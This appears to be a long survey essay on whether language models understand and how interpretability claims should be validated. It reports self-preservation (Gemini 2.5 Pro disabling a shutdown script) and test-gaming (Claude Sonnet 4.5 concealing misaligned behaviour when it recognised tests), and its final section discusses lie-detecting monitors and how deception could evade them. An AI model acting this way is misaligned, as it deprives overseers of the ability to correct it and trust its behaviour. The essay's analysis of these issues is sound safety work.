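Functionalists still have to decide whether good behaviour is enough for understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose memory holds every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. It could pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he was right, two systems can behave identically even though only one understands, and the difference must lie in how they work inside.

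Nobody could build Block's machine. If conversations were only 100 words long and each word had ten sensible options, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a language model that answers a wide range of new questions sensibly can't have stored every answer. A lookup table is practical for a small subject, though. The network that learned modular addition worked with 113 numbers, which make only 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, so it could have memorised them all.

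### From concepts to principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping the connections within it. They describe three kinds of understanding that a language model could have, each requiring a different mechanism.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. It requires a feature that responds to all of them and affects what the model does, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. Another example is a feature for eyes, which responds to the word "eye" in several languages, the colon in a typed smiley face, and code that draws eyes.

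State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to each other the way facts do. For a fixed fact, the mechanism can be a set of weights. Once a layer has combined "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature, strong weights from that feature can activate others for San Francisco and 1937, the year the bridge opened. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on the Othello network. They add that when researchers trained a version on championship games instead of random ones, its choice of move depended on squares far from the move. This suggests that it used the whole board, as a good player does.

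Principled understanding connects many facts through the rule behind them, and requires a circuit that carries out the rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the modular addition network, which treats numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. To add 55 and 71, it turns the hand 55 steps and then another 71, which takes it past the top to 13. It then scores every possible answer c to the sum of a and b:

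score of c = the sum, over several values of k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

For the right answer, 13, every cosine is 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell apart reliably. The score for 14 drops to −0.61 with k = 40, but another wrong answer, 30, then scores 0.99. That answer scores only 0.59 with k = 1. The network combines five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

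Early in training, the network correctly answered the sums it had seen but failed on others, so it was rather like Block's machine. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. The researchers disabled either the clock circuit or everything else at various points in training, and found that the circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Those memorised answers then faded because training penalised large weights. The network answered its training sums perfectly both before and after this change, so those answers alone could not have revealed it.

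This is a clear case of a network replacing memory with a rule. Whether having the rule amounts to understanding is less clear, because a pocket calculator also has a general rule for adding, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned the rule by itself, from examples. But if understanding depends on present organisation, it is hard to see why the network's history should matter so much.

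### Many mechanisms at once

A model with a good mechanism for a task may also have several bad ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some little more than memorised text or crude rules of thumb.

When a Claude model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path responds to words like "plays" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. The Othello network has rules that apply only to particular squares, and neurons that track how far the game has gone and make moves common at that stage more likely.

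These mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of simple arguments. But models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to the content and overpower the circuit. In another experiment, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs and kept those that matter for many. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

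People use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They conclude that language models have some forms of understanding, but that a model's success on a task doesn't show whether a mechanism for understanding or a collection of shortcuts produced it. Finding the mechanism only partly solves this problem, because a confirmed circuit for logic shows that the model can reason by logical form, but not that it will do so on a given argument.

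### Should behaviour come first?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers looking for beliefs, desires and intentions inside models are working at the wrong level. They call the internal methods "too fragile" for this purpose. One reason is that results can depend on which concepts researchers think to test, as happened when researchers probed the Othello network for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours".

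Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't rule out mental states other than belief, such as acceptance. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant between situations, while what someone merely accepts can change with the practical stakes. They argue that an accepted claim could meet much the same standards that philosophers have proposed for beliefs in language models. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the model does.

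They want severe tests of behaviour, which a model without the ability would almost certainly fail, and which vary the model's instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. For example, they describe a study in which Geng and others asked models for their opinions on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after they had debated or read about the subject. A probe trained on short, isolated sentences could easily miss such shifts.

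A defender of internal evidence can accept all this and still cite Block's machine. Two systems that work differently might behave the same way in every situation researchers try. Behaviour is especially hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in the blackmail test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave strategically when they detect that they are being observed.

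The experiment on belief and acceptance could also examine the model's internal activity. Researchers could raise the stakes without changing the evidence, and check whether the supposed belief inside the model stays the same. This would be more informative than the model's answers alone, since a model might change what it says without changing what it represents as true.

Friedman and Duede's own comparison with neuroscience supports combining behavioural and internal evidence. Researchers who studied electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only when they watched the fish hunt, and when they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Watching behaviour showed them which signals to test, but they still had to study the fish's internal activity to find the mechanism.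 Friedman and Duede don't reject internal research, and their charge of fragility is convincing against a claim that relies on one probe and one set of sentences. It is less convincing against a mechanism that researchers have tested by intervening in many different situations.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

If a model understands gravity, it should be able to use gravity for more than one task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and others tested this with a transformer they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was a list of the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. The transformer predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

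Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team trained the model a little further to predict this force, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

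F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

The team also ran a small test on three commercial language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although anyone who guessed that the numbers were gravitational forces could have calculated the others from the distances. These models can state Newton's law, so they presumably failed to recognise that it applied.

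The study doesn't show that what models learn from prediction is useless for other tasks. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves could be trained to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit model's failure largely on its design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby places. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the models received.

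| Past positions visible | How well probes read the shape of the orbit (R²) | How well probes read the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the model apparently fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued it, much as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it represented the force, as Newton would have. Two positions are enough because, over short intervals,

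next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time interval)²

This also makes the second result less surprising. To predict accurately from two positions, a model has to calculate something very close to the last term, and a planet's acceleration is proportional to the force on it. Liu and colleagues found the forces with linear probes. That doesn't show that the model could apply them to a new task, which is what Vafa's team had required.

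The models with long histories also made better predictions, so anyone who chose a model by its accuracy would have picked one that represented forces less precisely. Such a model has still learned something true about orbits, and by Freeborn's standard it might well understand them. But it would not understand gravity, which also explains tides and falling apples.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

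A student who can define a haiku correctly can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If language models make different kinds of mistake, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

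The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 28% of the time. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

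Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model judge examples it had produced earlier. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study by Mancoridis and colleagues for having no human baseline. The study gives examples of mistakes that Mancoridis and colleagues think no person who understood the concept would make, but without testing people it is hard to know how many of the failures occurred because the tasks were difficult. The post's author nevertheless doubts that people would fail as often and accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly.

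Some failures may also have causes other than a poor grasp of the concept. Language models process text as words and word fragments, without hearing it, so they could understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one. A person deaf from birth might have the same difficulty. Being unable to hear words can't explain the mistakes about game theory, though.

### Newer models and new proofs

Models have improved so much since these studies that the same failure rates can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026, but more recent tests have found related gaps. *TempoBench* (2025) reports that leading models could simulate a system's steps with 75% to 96% accuracy but were worse at identifying which conditions had caused an outcome. Models that didn't reason at length found about 94% of the true causes, but only about 48% of the causes they listed were correct. With extended reasoning,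 about 65% were correct, but the models found only about 52% of the true causes.

*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models challenge faulty premises when they make recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, or 21%, the model identified the fault in its written reasoning but not in its final answer. In these cases, the model grasped the problem but failed to act on it.

AI's results in mathematics suggest the opposite. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes AI-written proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of calculating with additions and multiplications. Both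 results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

These are severe tests of mathematical ability. Nobody had a proof for the models to memorise, and a proof that misapplied a definition would almost certainly fail the check. So it is no longer plausible, at least in mathematics, that language models in general can define concepts but not apply them. The proofs also weaken a doubt that Beckmann and Queloz discuss about whether models can work out new principles after training or only reuse procedures they have already learned. A new proof may be built from familiar techniques, but the model still has to find the right combination, which mathematicians had failed to do for decades.

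A correct proof doesn't show how the model found it or whether the same ability carries over to other subjects. A model that can prove a theorem about waves might still fail to notice that gravity explains a column of numbers. Researchers could learn more by changing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the model which steps of the proof still work. A mathematician who understood the proof could usually tell them, while someone who had only checked it line by line might have to check every line again.

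## What should be required before such a claim is trusted?

Regulators and AI companies may have to act on claims about a model's internals long before philosophers agree on what understanding is, but they have no accepted standard for judging such claims. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards of interpretability research as still evolving. Several groups have proposed rules, and each set would catch different mistakes.

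### Saying what the evidence is supposed to show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which behaviour they are explaining and on which inputs, which questions the explanation must answer, and which kinds of explanation they considered. They should also report how often the best explanation is wrong, how much it varies with the sample and settings, and what the same method finds in null models. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

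Comparing against null models would reveal whether a probe reads sentiment just as well from a random network. Stating the task helps because a researcher who compares three possible explanations will always find a best one, and readers need to know that the short list of explanations was an assumption. None of these steps requires retraining a large model, and some null tests, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations in one layer, take at most one extra run.

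Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose five requirements, borrowing a custom from economics. A paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a separate section. For each main assumption, it should give a test, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. It should also discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the assumptions failed.

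For example, researchers who explain behaviour using a sparse autoencoder's features usually assume that these features are the network's basic units. Patrick Leask and others found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated their assumption, readers would have known what to check.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a performance measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without explaining why. In a second audit, of 30 papers, between 19 and 26 treated a performance measure this way, depending on how strictly the auditors counted. That audit also found no dedicated sections, but the auditors saw only titles, abstracts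 and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has one. The smaller audit is better evidence, though a single person did the coding and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random.

Disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. The section's value depends on someone testing the assumptions in it.

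### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four tests for an explanation that describes a network as a series of steps:

1. Run the explanation from the beginning, and compare its state after each step with the network's.
2. Give each step the network's own preceding state, and check that step separately.
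3. Replace everything in the network up to a given step with the explanation's version, and see whether the final answer changes.
4. Replace only that step, and see whether the final answer changes.

The explanation's error on each test is the share of inputs on which it fails. Checking each step separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time.

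Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a small transformer that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly. It seemed to work by trying combinations, using 34 neurons that each responded to formulas satisfied by particular combinations. The researchers wrote a simple description of each neuron, which lists the combinations that switch it on, and a detailed one, which also allows some combinations to switch it off.

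The simple description got the neurons' state wrong for up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the detailed one. But when the researchers put the descriptions back into the network, the simple one changed at most 0.3% of the answers and the detailed one 1.3%. Comparing only the answers would therefore have favored the simple description, even though it was less accurate about the neurons' state.

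The results also depend on how closely the states have to match. The researchers also tested the clock explanation of the modular addition network. It matched perfectly when they counted two states as the same whenever they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared the numbers to one decimal place, one step almost never matched. A larger limitation is that the tests need a complete step-by-step explanation, which nobody has for a large language model.

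Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set standards that also apply to partial explanations. A claim should be falsifiable (a test could prove it wrong), reproducible, and able to predict what the model will do in new situations. Their example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the system chooses the masculine form. A researcher might conclude that the system defaults to the masculine for doctors. But if every doctor in the examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both explanations would hold up if the experiment were repeated on similar sentences, but they make different predictions about whether the neuron would be active for a male nurse.

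Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by these standards, and none clearly met all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide using concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show where in a text a model looks | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

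These are overall judgements, not measurements. Probing's "yes" for reproducibility establishes little, because a probe meant to detect truth could instead detect general agreement in every repetition.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus more on the order in which researchers ask questions. They argue that researchers should first ask whether they are studying the right kind of object, such as a neuron or a pattern across many neurons, and whether the network uses the information there. Researchers should then ask what the object does, how it depends on other parts, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks. At every stage, they should also ask how much the answer depends on how they measured it.

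For example, when experimenters briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain in mice preparing to move, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. This suggests that each side can restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

Hu and colleagues expect researchers to return to earlier questions as they learn more, and don't want them to use the principles as a fixed checklist. The principles are therefore helpful for planning experiments, but a regulator can't use them to decide when a claim can be trusted.

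### Would another analyst reach the same conclusion?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network did the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such disagreement reasonable choices of method can cause. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description. The test used GPT-2 Small and the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale took several options for each of seven choices, such as how to ablate a component and how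 to score the result, from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers it was mostly in. The chance that two analyses disagree is then

1 − [the sum, over all the statements, of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

where n is the number of analyses that gave a particular statement and N is the total number.

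The answer was 73%. The most common explanation for the behaviour, given in 41% of the analyses, was a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, given in 28%, was a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Even the loosest standard Mahale considered for filing such evidence would require 80% of analyses to agree.

Requiring the same score reduced disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they were in, disagreement fell to 27%. The rate for random circuits of equal size was 38%, so the real ones did carry some information. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But an analyst who reported only one of these circuits to a regulator would not have revealed the disagreement.

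Lan and colleagues propose continuous auditing on a public platform, where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms as they arise. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would also trace each claim to the graphs and assumptions that support it, and warn people relying on the claim if any of these failed.

Their worked example is an invented study that claims to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors reproduce its main results, but also notice a mistake that repeating the experiment exactly would never have revealed. The study scored each part only by how much it raised the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose a part raises this probability from 30% to 36% and the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 30%, while other outputs become less likely. By this measure, the part favours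 "urgent", although the odds of "urgent" over "non-urgent" have fallen from 1.5 to 1.2. The auditors conclude that hospitals can't yet rely on the study.

So far the platform is only a proposal. It would depend on researchers spending time on checks that bring little prestige, though Lan and colleagues hope that public records of people's reviews would help.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

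In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would concentrate on problems that matter for safety. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a goal it can't yet test directly.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. They had spent much of 2024 on them, partly trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from testing a practical prediction, that probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that these probes generally didn't.

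Simple methods sometimes worked surprisingly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. The team tested this claim about its motives without examining its activations. They told the model that shutting down took priority, and it always complied.

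The team also praise Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was enough to show that the original 0% was misleading, even though nobody had fully explained how the model recognised a test. Showing that 8% is the rate in ordinary use would take more evidence.

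A useful method still needs controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a method can seem useful on a benchmark that has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. The DeepMind team also warn against optimising for a proxy task until it no longer reflects the real goal.

Others worry that such demands will slow a young field. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suggest checking after a couple of weeks whether the work is making progress. Lan and colleagues answer a similar objection to auditing by saying that guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise. The salmon paper exempts exploratory work from its framework.

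That exemption seems right. A researcher should be free to report a strange pattern in a network without first running every control. The controls become necessary when someone wants to rely on the pattern, and how many are needed depends on the intended use.

### What carries over from climate modelling

Interpretability researchers can experiment directly on the networks they study, whereas climate scientists can run comparable experiments only on models of the climate. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without aerosols to see how much the Earth would have warmed, so a climate scientist may have to rely on a model's match with past observations. But anyone with a network's weights can copy it, run it again with one activation changed, and record every number it computes. A researcher with that access rarely has good reason to rely on a match alone, although outsiders studying a model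 like Claude often do because they lack it.

McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that inferring a mechanism from indirect measurements requires limits on what the mechanism could be, limits on how the measurements relate to it, and data that rival mechanisms would predict differently. In the nineteenth century, for example, foul smells did predict disease. More observations of this kind could not have refuted the theory that bad air caused disease, because germ theory predicted them too.

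Climate science has something of all three. Conservation of energy rules out many models before anyone compares them with data, scientists know roughly how thermometers and satellites go wrong, and data from ice ages can distinguish models that give similar results for the present. Interpretability researchers can produce any amount of new data, but they have much less of the other two. No known law governs how a belief must behave inside a network, and there is no accepted instrument for measuring deception. Two teams that disagree about whether a model is deceptive may therefore not be measuring the same thing, whereas climate scientists who disagree about future warming still agree on what a degree is.

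Interpretability researchers can therefore use the same kinds of checks as climate scientists, such as testing explanations on data they didn't use to develop them, tracing errors to particular parts, and distrusting agreement between methods that share an assumption. But they have less reason to be confident in the results, because they lack the support that climate models get from physics. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem climate scientists don't have.

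### A monitor for false statements

Suppose an AI company has a monitor that reads a model's activations and scores each answer by how likely it is to be false. The model gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 are false, and the staff have time to check 200. (The numbers in this example are invented.) They find 80 false answers by checking the 200 with the highest scores, whereas they would find about four by checking 200 at random.

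Before trusting the monitor for this purpose, the company needs to know that it works on recent answers from ordinary use. Finding 80 false answers among 200 is a rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The company should also try cheaper methods, such as having another model read the answers. If that finds 78, the activations add little. Since the monitor could stop working when the model or the users' questions change, staff should regularly check a random sample of answers with low scores.

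The monitor only helps the staff choose which answers to check, and the staff decide which are false. So it doesn't matter here whether the monitor detects falsehood or something that usually accompanies it, such as the model's uncertainty or an obscure subject.

Suppose the company wants to use the monitor to certify that the model doesn't lie. A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead, so a model that is honestly mistaken isn't lying. To test whether the monitor detects lies or only falsehoods, researchers could train a model to believe that a bridge opened in 1950, when it actually opened in 1937. A lie detector should respond when the model says 1937 to mislead someone, but not when it sincerely says 1950. A falsehood detector should do the opposite. A monitor tested only on ordinary true and false sentences could fail this test completely.

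The monitor would also have to catch lies that nobody told the model to tell. The DeepMind team give the example of a detector that responds only when a model openly states that it should lie, which could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers can train models to lie and test whether the monitor detects it, but a model that learned to lie by itself might do it differently. It might also have more than one way of producing a lie, as with the two components that could each cause a refusal. And if the developers trained the model until the monitor stopped responding, they might only teach it to lie in ways the monitor can't detect.

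Testing alone could not rule out rare lies, even with a perfect monitor. If a model lies in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no lies in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 tests without a detected lie, the company could be 95% confident only that the model lies in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, which could still mean up to ten lies a day. If the monitor catches only 60% of lies, the limit rises to about 17 a day. Both limits assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

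To go further, the company would need a well-tested account of how the model gets from what it takes to be true to what it says, covering every way the model could come to lie and holding in untested situations. Neel Nanda, who helped to found the field and works at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he doesn't see a path to understanding AI systems' thinking that deeply and reliably. If he is right, no company can honestly issue this certificate. The company could still report that the monitor caught 60% of certain kinds of lie in one version of the model under stated conditions. That would be a good reason to use the monitor alongside other safeguards, but not to leave the model unsupervised where a single lie could do serious harm.
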